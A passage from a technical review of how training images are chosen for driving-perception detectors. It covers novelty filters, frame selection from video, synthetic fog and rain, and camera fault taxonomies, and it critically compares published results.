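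The frozen filter gives an image the same score whether it arrives first or last, so its acceptance rate can rise only because the images change. Lindberg partly attributes the rise to the growing gap between the frozen scorer and the detector, which keeps learning, but the detector does not affect the filter's scores. A threshold that accepts 20% of one set of city images could accept any share of night or highway images. The images may have changed even within the first block, because they arrived in order of capture and could come from different places and seasons.

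The calibration may also have contributed to the drift. Lindberg set the threshold using the same 2,000 images that determined the covariance matrix. With fewer images than dimensions, all 2,000 lie at practically the same Mahalanobis distance from their mean, within the directions they span. A new image usually also deviates in directions where the reference set has no variance. Lindberg reduced this effect by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, but new images can still score higher than equally ordinary reference images. Setting the threshold on a few hundred separate city images would remove this bias. The bias is probably not the main cause of the drift, since the refreshed filters used the same calibration, with larger reference sets, and stayed near their target.

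The four main refreshed filters accepted 21% to 27% of the stream, but they did not consistently favour unfamiliar conditions. They accepted 30% to 34% of the first block, which was cloudy daytime city driving, and less of the rain and snow blocks that followed. Whether a frame counts as new depends on the order of the drive. The reservoir filters accepted 34% to 44% of the frames from the city at twilight and night, but only 5% to 7% of the later frames from larger urban roads in the dark, because the reference set already contained many dark images.

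### Why the original images have to stay

Dropping the 2,000 original images from the reference set at each refresh made selection worse than random. The mAP was 0.0021 below that of random selection with a window and 0.0013 below with a reservoir. No other refreshed filter in the single-stream experiments did worse than its random counterpart.

In the one-dimensional example, a window of only night images accepts 20% of further night images and 99.7% of day images. The filter then uses its budget on the conditions the detector learned first. Lindberg describes this as a shift in what counts as novel.

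With a reservoir, the acceptance rate fell to 14%. One likely reason is that accepted images are mostly outliers, and a Gaussian fitted to outliers is so wide that most new images fall well inside it. The random counterpart trained on 17% of the stream, so part of the reservoir's deficit may come from training on less data. The window comparison is fairer because the shares were closer, at 34% and 33%. The same window filter with the original images beat random choice by 0.0021, so keeping those images made a difference of about 0.004. The effect is plausible, but three runs per filter are too few to measure it precisely.

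### The gain over random choice

Lindberg compared each filter with a random filter that accepted almost the same share of images. The table gives mAP50:95 on a scale of 0 to 1, averaged over three seeds and the last five evaluations of each run. The last column comes from a second experiment with four simulated cars.

| Memory and scoring | Share accepted | mAP | Gain over random | Gain with four cars |
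|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, one Gaussian | 26% | 0.2421 | +0.0039 | +0.0005 |
| Window, two Gaussians | 27% | 0.2443 | +0.0038 | +0.0008 |
| Reservoir, one Gaussian | 23% | 0.2375 | +0.0007 | +0.0016 |
| Reservoir, two Gaussians | 21% | 0.2416 | +0.0067 | +0.0049 |

The gain of 0.0007 is smaller than the variation between seeds, so it is a null result. The frozen filter did 0.0033 worse than a random selection of 77%.

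The table does not reliably show which filter is best. When Lindberg reduced the memory from 1,500 images to 1,000, the reservoir's gain rose from 0.0007 to 0.0050 with one Gaussian and fell from 0.0067 to 0.0034 with two. But all eight filters that kept the original images beat random choice, and so did four in a repeat with the stream in order of capture. These twelve comparisons are not independent, because they share images and some random baselines, but their agreement still makes a small real gain likely.

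The best result looks more useful when measured by the training data it saves. The reservoir with two Gaussians reached 0.2416 with 21% of the stream, while random selection needed 33% to reach 0.2407. The filter therefore avoided training on roughly 10,500 images, but required computing an embedding for all 88,000.

The same filter had mixed results across conditions. It beat random choice on nine of twelve parts of the validation set, which was split by road, light and weather. Its largest gain, 0.011, came on clear city days, which closely resemble the original images. Its largest loss, 0.017, came on highways at twilight and night. Across all road types, it did better than random choice in darkness for much of the stream and about the same on wet and snowy roads. For a filter meant to find unfamiliar conditions, the largest gain and loss should have been nearly the other way around.

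### Four cars with one reference set

The second experiment used federated learning, in which several cars train copies of one detector on their own images and a server averages the copies. Four simulated cars each received images from a different setting: the city on clear and cloudy days, the city in bad weather or darkness, larger urban roads, and highways and the countryside. Each car processed up to 1,000 images in each of 30 rounds. The server gave more weight to cars that had accepted more images. It then refreshed the scorer, reference set and threshold for the whole fleet, using 375 accepted images from each car.

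In the first five rounds or so, the second and third cars accepted up to 60% of their images, while the first accepted fewer than 20%. By about the tenth round, all four accepted between 10% and 20%, because the shared reference set then included every car's conditions.

The two window filters improved on random choice by less than the variation between random seeds. The reservoir with two Gaussians reached 0.2259 mAP, about a third of the way from random choice (0.2210) to training on every image (0.2363). Tightening the threshold to aim for 10% instead of 20% lowered mAP by 0.006 to 0.011, mainly because the detector then trained for about half as many steps.

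The filters did less well in other settings. When each car processed 3,000 images between averaging rounds, the window filter with one Gaussian scored 0.019 below random choice, and the reservoir filter with two Gaussians matched random choice. When the stream was divided among the cars by date, this reservoir filter scored between 0.0010 below random and 0.0037 above. Lindberg recommends it as the only filter that never fell below random. That holds at the 20% threshold, but at 15% it fell 0.0010 below, and no other refreshed filter was tested on the stream divided by date.

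A real fleet would also have to send accepted images to the server so that the new scorer could re-embed them. Lindberg suggests computing the embeddings in the cars instead, to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

### Unfamiliar images with little to learn

Lindberg attributes the small gains to a mismatch between novelty and training value. A dark road with one car gets a high novelty score but gives the detector little to learn from, while a familiar city street may contain dozens of labelled objects. This differs from the problem of rare and difficult objects, because the image may contain hardly any objects.

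The class statistics support this explanation. Pedestrians appear in 85% of the city images in ZOD but in fewer than 2% of the highway images. For vulnerable vehicles, such as bicycles, the figures are 72% and 12%. These two classes make up two thirds of the mAP, and ordinary vehicles make up the rest. A filter that favours highways therefore adds few examples of the classes that determine most of the score.

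Lindberg did not directly test whether empty images explain the small gains. One test would be to compare the filter with a random selection that contains the same number of labelled objects, rather than the same number of images. If the filter's advantage grew, empty images would be a likely cause. Lindberg proposes adding object density or the detector's confidence to the score. In fog, this could backfire, as it does with class prototypes, because objects that the detector misses would not count.

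The training procedure probably limited the gains too. The detector trained on each accepted image for only two passes and never revisited it, and its accuracy on earlier conditions declined as the stream moved on. Random selection had the same limits, so they don't favour either method, but they reduce the difference that choosing good images can make.

### Near-copies in real video

Continuous video contains many nearly identical frames, a problem that the ZOD snapshots largely avoid. The simplest remedy is to keep fewer frames. Gohari and colleagues recorded ten frames a second and kept two, because frames a tenth of a second apart were almost identical. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that removing near-copies does not necessarily reduce accuracy and can even raise it when camera views overlap.

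More selective methods can also run at video speed. *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording* (Reis, Ransiek et al., 2025) describes a method that scores 32 frames a second and keeps updating what counts as normal.

Zhu and Yoon designed FrameScope to choose frames in the car and request labels from a larger detector in the cloud. It favours frames close to a sample from the new conditions, so it needs that sample in advance, whereas Lindberg's filter favours frames far from the old conditions. A further weight in FrameScope is meant to favour moments of rapid change, such as a sharp turn, but in the published formula it multiplies both the top and the bottom of a fraction and cancels out. Unless the code differs from the formula, the weight has no effect. Zhu and Yoon report consistent gains over random selection and simpler rules, but the weight may not have produced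 them.

### Choosing by visual change and variety

*Which Frames Matter?*, by Avena, Sobrinho and colleagues at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reports a much larger gain from a method called SHIFT, which is unrelated to the simulated dataset of the same name. The method looks for frames that differ from one another within each clip and uses no reference set.

It starts with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The change at frame $x_t$ and the total change up to that point are

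$$v_t = 1-\text{SSIM}(x_t,x_{t-1}), \qquad I(t)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}v_s$$

The algorithm divides the clip's total change into equal parts and takes one candidate frame from each. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 150 frames with a change of 0.001 per frame, then turns for 150 frames with a change of 0.01 per frame. The wait contributes 0.15 to the total and the turn contributes 1.5, so if the algorithm takes eleven candidates, one comes from the wait and ten come from the turn.

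The second stage reduces the candidates to the final budget $k$. It uses a matrix $L$ of cosine similarities between their embeddings, which come from a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, and looks for the set

$$S^*=\arg\max_{|S|=k}\ \log\det(L_S+\lambda I)$$

where $L_S$ contains only the similarities within $S$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant for numerical stability. For two frames with similarity $s$, the determinant without the constant is $1-s^2$. Its logarithm is −3.9 for a similarity of 0.99 and −0.3 for a similarity of 0.5, so the rule strongly prefers the more varied pair. A greedy algorithm adds the frame that raises the total most. The method needs the complete clip before it can start, so it suits a car that stores short recordings better than one that must decide frame by frame.

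Avena and colleagues also built a benchmark of 160 ten-second dashboard clips with bounding boxes in all 48,000 frames. They used 110 clips for training, 15 for validation and 35 for testing. The table shows mAP50:95, on a scale of 0 to 100, for YOLO11X, a large detector already trained on COCO.

| Selection method | 1% of frames | 3.3% | 10% | 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
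| Evenly spaced in time | 20.8 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 26.3 |
| SHIFT | 28.9 | 31.3 | 31.6 | 31.9 |

Training on all the frames gave 25.3. SHIFT thus did better with three frames from each clip than the full set did with 300.

### How could fewer frames win?

In Lindberg's experiments, accepting more images also meant training for more steps. Avena and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set, so a detector given 1% of the frames trained on each one about 100 times as often as a detector given the full set. This is a fair test of which frames to use, but it removes any advantage a larger set could gain from longer training.

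The random baseline suggests that the full set's lower score was not due to too few training steps. With a random third of the frames, each frame got three times as much training, but the model still scored only 25.4. This result also limits how much the near-copies themselves can have hurt performance. Evenly spaced frames did slightly better, at 26.3, so thinning alone explains about one point of SHIFT's 6.6-point lead over the full set.

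The rest has to come from which frames were chosen, or from something else in the experiment. SHIFT takes the same number of frames from every clip, so it changes the balance only within each ten-second clip. At 3.3%, that means ten frames per clip. Evenly spaced frames scored 21.7, frames spaced by visual change scored 29.3 without the second stage, and evenly spaced candidates with the second stage scored 30.9. Each stage alone added eight or nine points by choosing a different ten frames from the same clip. That is surprisingly large for such a modest change, and other researchers should reproduce it before anyone cuts a labelling budget because of it.

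The benchmark is also small. Its 35 test clips contain 10,500 frames but cover less than six minutes of driving. One rival method scored 27.1 with 10% of the frames but 22.6 with 16.7%, so results can vary by several points. Avena and colleagues mention repeated runs only for random choice. SHIFT led at all seven budgets, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain its lead, but every result depends on the same few test scenes.

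A rare class could also account for much of SHIFT's lead. The mAP averages six classes, one of which is animals, and the paper gives no results by class. A gain of about 34 points in one class and none in the other five would produce SHIFT's 5.6-point lead over the next-best method at 33.3%.

The paper also gives no score for YOLO11X before the additional training. COCO already includes cars, people, bicycles and several animals, so training on 110 short clips could have damaged some of what the detector had learned. SHIFT might then have scored higher partly because training on its frames did less damage. Splitting the data by clip prevents frames from the same clip from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the paper does not say whether clips from the same drive can appear in both. Such overlap could raise all the scores without necessarily favouring SHIFT.

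The two studies are compatible. In the four-car experiment, training on every ZOD image gave the best score, but those images included few near-duplicates, and each one added training steps.

### Weather and camera faults

Lindberg's thesis has limited evidence on weather. It reports separate scores for darkness, wet roads and snowy roads, but the "wet" group includes wet roads under a clear sky. Fog has no block of its own. Lindberg had only about 12 foggy images of the city by day and grouped them with the cloudy ones. The thesis shows that the filter responds to changes in light and setting and has some benefit in darkness, but not whether it helps in fog.

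The Rio de Janeiro clips vary in weather and time of day, but Avena and colleagues don't report separate scores for each condition. The training and test clips also come from the same collection. A higher average score on these clips is therefore not evidence that SHIFT helps a detector handle weather missing from its training data.

Neither study tests sensor faults, but the formulas suggest that SHIFT could handle some of them badly. Random image noise makes consecutive frames differ, so SHIFT could pick most of a clip's candidates from a few noisy seconds. A frozen picture adds no visual change, so SHIFT would pick hardly any candidates from it. Steady dirt on the lens would also add almost no visual change, so SHIFT would not particularly favor the dirty frames, even if those were exactly the frames where the detector failed.

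## Choosing among synthetic weather and corrupted images

Because real examples are scarce, developers use software to add fog, rain or noise to clear images and keep the existing labels. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner et al., 2024) found fewer than 100 rainy images and fewer than 20 foggy ones among the BDD100K images labelled for semantic segmentation. Software can produce any number of images at any severity, so developers are limited by how many images they can train on, not how many they can label, and have to choose which kinds and severities to include. The results in *A-BDD* suggest that developers can use distance scores to reject the worst generated images but not to rank the rest.

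### How software adds fog

The standard fog model computes the foggy brightness $I$ of each pixel from its clear brightness $J$:

$$I = J\,t + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-b\,d}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the object in metres, $b$ is the density of the fog, $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ falls to 5%, or about $3/b$, so $b = 0.03$ gives a visibility of 100 metres.

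In clear weather, a dark car might have a brightness of $J = 0.2$ on a scale of 0 to 1. In fog with $A = 0.8$ and $b = 0.03$, $t = 0.74$ at 10 metres and the car's brightness becomes 0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.36. At 50 metres, $t = 0.22$ and its brightness becomes 0.67, close to the fog's 0.8. If the road beside the car has a brightness of 0.6 in clear weather, the difference in brightness between the car and the road shrinks from 0.4 to 0.30 at 10 metres and 0.09 at 50 metres.

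The formula assumes uniform fog with a single brightness, so it produces no patches of thicker fog and no glow around headlights. Assion and colleagues point out that a well-known set of foggy street scenes made this way also lacks a grey sky and blur that varies with distance. A real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog, but the formula fades the noise already in the clear photograph, so distant objects can look too clean.

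The software also needs the distance to whatever each pixel shows. For A-BDD, the neural network DepthAnything estimated these distances from single photographs. If such a network places the car at 30 metres when it is actually 50 metres away, $t$ rises from 0.22 to 0.41 and the car stands out almost twice as clearly as it should.

Rain is harder to imitate because it has several effects at once. Hsiang and Chen (2024), in *Development of an Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification*, found that falling drops alone barely changed their simulated images. They added the reduced visibility of heavy rain and modelled drops on the windscreen separately.

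### Scoring a generated image

A generated image's distance from the clean data measures how much the software changed it, but not whether it resembles real weather. Closeness to real bad-weather images addresses that problem, but measuring it requires some real examples, which can be unlabeled. The most direct score is the effect on the detector, which developers can measure by comparing its output on the original and generated images, or by training it on the generated images and testing it.

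A-BDD makes it possible to compare these scores. It contains 35 altered versions of the same 1,820 clear or overcast daytime images from BDD100K. They cover seven effects, including dense fog, puddles, rain streaks and sun glare, at five levels each. Assion and colleagues made 15 further versions with Albumentations, an open-source library.

They measured distances between whole sets of images, mainly with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of each set, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and covariance matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$, and computes

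$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(S_1+S_2-2(S_1S_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Sets with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2 are therefore 9 + 1 = 10 apart. The embeddings come from Inception-v3, a network trained on everyday photographs. A second measure, CMMD, applies maximum mean discrepancy to CLIP embeddings, which avoids the Gaussian assumption and works with fewer images.

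In BDD100K, the FID from real rain images was 73.6 for real clear images and 64.9 for overcast ones. The closest A-BDD set, with wet streets and drops on the lens, had an FID of 62.0. The closest Albumentations set, at 80.9, simulated sun rather than rain. A low FID from real rain can therefore partly reflect how little the software has changed an ordinary street scene.

### Did the closest images help most?

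To test the effect on training, Assion and colleagues fine-tuned a segmentation network trained on BDD100K separately on each of the 50 sets. They scored the resulting networks on ACDC's rain images. The table shows mean IoU, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the original network and six of the 50 fine-tuned ones.

| Images used for fine-tuning | FID from clear BDD100K | FID from ACDC rain | Mean IoU in ACDC rain |
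|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50.67 |
| Overcast, level 1 | 50 | 123 | 50.84 |
| Puddles, level 5 | 57 | 118 | 50.84 |
| Rain streaks, level 2 | 63 | 126 | 52.09 |
| Dense fog, level 2 | 65 | 136 | 50.24 |
| Combined rain effects, level 5 | 159 | 182 | 48.37 |
| Albumentations fog, setting 3 | 224 | 235 | 51.32 |

Within A-BDD, the overcast set is the closest to clear images and barely improved the network. The set of combined rain effects at full strength is the farthest and made the network worse. Rain streaks lie between them and helped most. But dense fog at level 2 is about as far from clear images as rain streaks are, and it made the network slightly worse, so the kind of change matters as well as the amount.

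Across the 35 A-BDD sets, mean IoU had a correlation of −0.77 with FID from ACDC rain and −0.53 with CMMD. Assion and colleagues conclude that such distances can guide data selection. The published values support a narrower conclusion, that FID can help rule out the most distant sets. Nine sets have an FID above 130 from ACDC rain, and seven of them scored below the original network. Among the other 26 sets, the correlation with FID is about +0.2, so being closer to real rain brought no benefit. The best set, rain streaks at level 2, was the 22nd closest.

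Two Albumentations sets are further counterexamples. The library's third fog setting was the farthest from ACDC rain of all 50 sets, yet it was the most useful of the library's 15. The set closest to ACDC rain, which simulated sun, raised mean IoU by only 0.2.

Even the best gain, 1.4 points, is uncertain. For each set, the researchers chose the best of 30 training epochs using the same ACDC images as for the final score, which favours lucky results. They also did not fine-tune a network on the 1,820 unaltered images for comparison. Training on the five sets with sun glare and shadows, which have little to do with rain, still raised the score by 0.3 points on average, so some of the improvement may come from further training or from the choice of epoch. The experiment tested segmentation, and detection could respond differently.

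Assion and colleagues also trained a weather classifier on real photographs and ran it on the same generated images. At levels 3 to 5, the levels that lowered accuracy in rain, it labelled over 91% of the images with combined rain effects as fog. At level 1, it labelled 46% as fog and about 10% as rain, although these images' CMMD was slightly lower for rain (4.03) than for fog (4.09).

A contrastive score predicted the classifier's answers better than plain distance did. For each condition other than the target, it divides the set's distance from that condition by the set's distance from the target. It then adds up these ratios and subtracts the number of other conditions. A set at distance 4 from real fog and 6 from each of three other conditions scores 3 × 6/4 − 3 = 1.5, while a set equally far from all four scores 0. With CMMD as the distance, the score's correlation with the classifier's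 answers was 0.96 for fog and 0.90 for rain. A score of this type is a better choice than plain distance for retrieving a specific kind of weather, but nobody tested whether it also predicts gains from training.

### Training on fog or removing it

A car can also try to remove fog from each image before detection. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) compares this approach with training the detector on foggy images. It uses the CARLA simulator, which provides the exact distance for every pixel. Each of the 132,996 frames has a clear version and versions in light, moderate and dense fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The labels cover cars, trucks and larger vehicles such as vans, but not pedestrians or two-wheelers.

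The researchers trained YOLOv8-m, a medium-sized detector, on clear frames and tested it on foggy frames with and without three fog-removal methods. They also trained a separate detector on each fog density. The table shows mAP50 on a scale of 0 to 1. The detector trained on clear frames scored 0.692 when tested on clear frames.

| Method | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
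| Clear training, fog left in | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| DehazeFormer-S, as published | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.327 |
| DehazeFormer-S, fine-tuned on FogDrive | 0.609 | 0.559 | below 0.438 |
| Dark channel prior | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Training on fog of the same density | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

The best removal method recovered between 40% and 50% of the lost accuracy. Training on fog recovered all of it in light and moderate fog and 89% in dense fog. The score in moderate fog exceeded the clear-weather score. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog simplifies the task by hiding background clutter while every labelled vehicle is still close enough to see.

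Fog removal has limits because, under the fog model, recovering the clear brightness means computing $J = (I-A)/t + A$, which divides any error in the foggy image by $t$. This multiplies the error by 4.5 for the dark car at 50 metres and by 20 at 100 metres.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards fog training. Each fog-trained detector was tested at exactly the fog density it was trained on, which would be impossible to guarantee in a real car. The detector used with the removal methods was never trained on dehazed images, and such training might have narrowed the gap. However, the gap in dense fog is large, at 0.21 in mAP50.

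### Why image quality is the wrong score

A common way to judge a restored image is peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between its pixels and those of the clean original. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, with higher values for closer matches. The other common measure is SSIM, the structural similarity index used earlier for choosing video frames.

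In light fog, the fine-tuned neural network DehazeFormer-S reached a PSNR of 26.4 and an SSIM of 0.890. The dark channel prior, a 2009 method that needs no training, reached only 13.0 and 0.648, worse than the untreated foggy images at 14.0 and 0.746. Although its squared error was 22 times the network's, the dark channel prior gave a higher mAP50 (0.627 against 0.609). In moderate and dense fog, the network again had far better image quality but no real advantage in detection.

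Panwar and colleagues attribute this to the strong contrast the older method restores, which helps a detector find outlines even when the colours are wrong. PSNR can be badly misleading. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 preserves all the edges but gives a PSNR of 20 dB, while erasing a distant car that covers 0.1% of the image and differs from the road by 0.2 gives 44 dB. Filtering generated or restored images by PSNR would therefore favour the image without the car.

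### One fog density or several

Panwar and colleagues also compared training on one fog density with training on a mixture, this time for 3D detection. TransFusion-L uses only lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. The table shows mAP, on a scale of 0 to 1, averaged over tests in light, moderate and dense fog. The percentages are shares of the available training scenes at each density.

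| Training data | TransFusion-L | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog, 20% | 0.852 | 0.828 |
| Dense fog, 20% | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| All three densities, 8% each | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| All three densities, 20% each | 0.855 | 0.829 |

The small mixture did best on average with both models. The large mixture used two and a half times as much data and scored slightly lower, although it placed boxes more accurately. In dense fog, BEVFusion did better after training on dense fog alone (0.776) than on the small mixture (0.750).

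Mixing beats light fog alone by at most 0.01, and two details of the experiment could account for some of that advantage. The small mixture contained a fifth more training data than either single density, and the score reported for each combination of training and test data came from the checkpoint that did best on that test set. Mixing is still a sensible default when nobody knows how dense the fog will be, since it was never far behind.

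### Dropping overlapping corruptions

An older approach treats two corruptions as duplicates if training on one protects against the other. Hsiang and Chen measure a detector's robustness to a corruption, $RS$, by the ratio of its corrupted score to its clean score. They train a standard detector on clean images and one further detector for each corruption. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is

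$$O = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{RS_2(M_1)-RS_2(M_0)}{RS_2(M_2)-RS_2(M_0)}+\frac{RS_1(M_2)-RS_1(M_0)}{RS_1(M_1)-RS_1(M_0)}\Big]\Big)$$

where $M_0$ is the standard detector and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the detectors trained on each corruption. Suppose fog training raises robustness to fog from 0.5 to 0.9 and to rain from 0.7 to 0.8, while rain training raises the same two figures to 0.7 and 0.9. Each kind of training then provides half the benefit of the other on the other's corruption, and the overlap is 0.5.

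The algorithm finds the corruption that overlaps with the most others by more than a chosen threshold, keeps it, drops those others and repeats. The simulated tests covered nine corruptions: fog, rain, drops on the windscreen and six patterns of defective pixels. With a threshold of 0.4, the algorithm kept fog, windscreen drops and small clusters of defective pixels.

The researchers then narrowed the severity, training for each remaining corruption only on the range in which accuracy fell most steeply. For fog, this was visibility between 50 and 20 metres. The 2023 preprint of the same study compares a detector trained on these three sets and one clean set with another trained on all 62 sets, which covered every corruption and severity. Their AP, averaged over all the corruptions, differed by 0.7 points out of 100 in city scenes and 0.8 on highways. At the training speed given in the preprint,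 training takes about 5 hours on four sets and about 73 hours on 62.

The saving is real, but much of it may come from redundancy in the 62 sets. The paper doesn't test four sets chosen at random, so the algorithm's value is unclear. The algorithm also needs ten trained detectors before it can compare nine corruptions.

The overlap between fog and rain is also less reliable because the simulated rain included a fog-like loss of visibility. In ACDC's real images, fog and rain are the most distant pair of conditions by FID, at 118, and are farther apart than either is from clear weather. It would therefore be risky to drop real rain images because training on fog covers simulated rain.

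### Ordering lidar frames by sensitivity

Instead of dropping images, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, change the order in which a detector sees them. They make one corrupted copy of every clean lidar frame, using rain, snow, noise, clutter, or a higher or lower density of points. An ensemble of seven trained detectors then processes both versions, and the frame's sensitivity score is

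$$u = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \Delta_{\text{box}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{miss}}$$

The first term is the average change in confidence for objects found in both versions. The second is the average of one minus the bird's-eye-view IoU of their boxes. The third is the share of detections without a match. Training uses all the clean and corrupted frames, ordered from lowest to highest score, and repeats that order every epoch.

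The formula can rank a frame in which corruption hides every car as easier than one in which it hides a single car. If the ensemble finds four cars in a clean frame and three of them in the corrupted copy, with an average confidence change of 0.2 and an average IoU of 0.8, the score is 0.2 + (1 − 0.8) + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.525. If corruption hides all four cars, no matches remain, so the first two terms are zero by definition and the score is 0.5.

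The table shows how the order affects PointRCNN's car detection on KITTI at the middle of three difficulty levels. AP is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training order | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.59 | 64.86 |
| By detector confidence | 80.66 | 66.58 |
| By sensitivity, low to high | 82.12 | 67.12 |

Sensitivity order scored 2.5 points higher than random order on clean data and 2.3 points higher on corrupted data. All three detectors trained on the same frames, so more data cannot explain the gain. Sensitivity order beat the simpler confidence order by only 0.5 points on corrupted data, and Han and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. In a smaller version of PointRCNN, leaving out the ordering lowered the score on corrupted data by 1.2 points for cars and 7.0 points for pedestrians.

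The test data used the same six corruptions at the same severity as the training data, which is the easiest level of test. The method keeps every frame, so it does not reduce the number of training images. A selection method could use the same score to decide which corrupted copies to keep, but the published experiments do not test this.

### How severe is too severe?

Generated images keep the labels of their clear originals, which limits how severe the corruption can usefully be. In FogDrive's dense fog, $b$ is 0.06 and the labels extend to 100 metres. At that distance, a brightness difference of 0.4 between a car and the road shrinks to 0.001. An eight-bit image has brightness steps of 0.004, so the car disappears from the image but still has a labelled box. With these values, every car beyond about 77 metres disappears in the same way.

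Training on such boxes rewards a detector for guessing cars in blank fog, and testing on them counts misses that no detector could avoid. Since the software computes $t$ for every pixel, developers could automatically remove a box when the object's remaining contrast falls below a chosen level. A distance score would not reveal the problem, because a frame of blank fog is very far from clear images and would score high.

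Whether a generated image is too mild depends on the training set as well as the image. For example, Xu's artificial night scenes added almost nothing when half the training set already showed real nights. Developers should therefore measure how far a generated image is from the whole current training set, including real bad-weather images, not only from clear daytime scenes.

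## Real sensor faults and what distance scores miss

A distance score can detect that a camera is badly out of focus but not that its video has frozen, because every frozen frame is an ordinary picture. Both faults occur in real cameras, but published tests of distance scores mostly cover faults that change the whole image.

### What goes wrong with a camera

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano (2026), sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by root cause. The paper uses "fault" broadly to include mud and fog as well as broken parts. The table gives two camera examples from each category.

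| Category | Fault | Physical cause | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Broken lens | An impact cracks the glass | Cracks and scattered light |
| Hardware | Bright lines | Intense light, for example from a lidar laser, damages pixels | Permanent bright lines |
| Environmental | Dirty window | Mud, dirt or insects stick to the protective glass | Blind patches |
| Environmental | Condensation | Humid air leaves a film of moisture | Blur |
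| Calibration | White-balance error | The camera applies the wrong colour gains | A warm or cool tint |
| Calibration | Misaligned mounting | Vibration shifts the camera relative to the other sensors | A normal image from the wrong angle |
| Software | Silent failure | The camera's driver crashes | The last good frame repeats |
| Software | Incomplete demosaicing | The image processor fails to rebuild full colour from the raw sensor values | Pixelated images |
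| Combined | Broken lens and condensation | A crack lets moisture in | Severe, changing distortion |
| Combined | Misaligned mounting and fog | The camera shifts while fog weakens its view | Faint objects that no longer line up with the lidar data |

The same symptom can have causes in several categories. Blur can come from a broken vibration-reduction system (hardware), condensation (environmental) or drifting focus (calibration). A distance score depends only on the symptom, so it can help find blurred images but not determine whether the lens needs replacing or wiping.

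Many of the camera entries come from Secci and Ceccarelli (2020), *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how each part of a device can fail and traces the consequences, and published code that reproduces the failures in images. Possenti and colleagues extend the approach to lidar and radar and add the combined faults.

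### Ninety-four simulated faults

Possenti and colleagues also released software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Of the camera routines, 15 simulate hardware faults, 13 environmental, 4 calibration, 6 software and 3 combined. Most have four levels of severity. A fault lasts for a run of frames, during which a crack keeps its shape while random noise changes from frame to frame. The software records the fault's type, severity and affected part for every frame, so a researcher could use it to measure how well a distance score separates each kind of fault from clean images.

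Such a tool is useful because public datasets of difficult driving focus heavily on weather, as Possenti and colleagues found in their review. They contain far fewer examples of hardware, calibration, software and combined faults. A selection method tested only on these datasets has therefore hardly been tested on faults inside the camera.

Possenti and colleagues describe several limits of the simulated faults. The routines imitate visible symptoms rather than the underlying physics, and nobody has calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so "severe" condensation in the software may be milder or worse than anything on a real car. The routines also draw dead pixels as small clusters to keep them visible, whereas real dead pixels are usually isolated. A distance score could easily register the clusters but miss isolated dead pixels. The paper shows the camera faults on a single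 frame and does not test a detector. Possenti and colleagues recommend treating results from the software as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

### Two safety standards

Two standards divide these cases. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. In its terms, a damaged pixel is a fault, the wrong brightness value it produces is an error, and an emergency brake that no longer works as intended because of that value is a failure. ISO 21448, also called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, such as an intact camera in dense fog.

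Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults mainly to ISO 26262, and environmental faults to ISO 21448. Combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, can involve both standards. A camera that drifts out of calibration as it ages may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis.

This distinction matters for data selection because performance limitations and faults usually require different evidence. Training on more fog images can reduce a performance limitation in fog. With a broken lens, developers need more than a somewhat better detector. They also have to show that the car detects the fault and responds safely. Developers often use fault injection to measure how many faults the car's safety mechanisms catch.

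### Real photographs under bad settings

In principle, a distance score should register many sensor faults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras and worn, vibrating sensor mountings among the causes of covariate shift, along with heavier rain or fog than the designers expected.

The largest test with a real camera gives reason for doubt. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built ImageNet-ES by displaying 2,000 photographs of everyday objects on a screen in a dark room and photographing the screen. They varied the camera's light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture, using 64 manual combinations for half of the photographs and 27 for the other half, and also took five automatic shots of each photograph. They repeated all of this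 with the ceiling lamps on and off, which produced 202,000 images.

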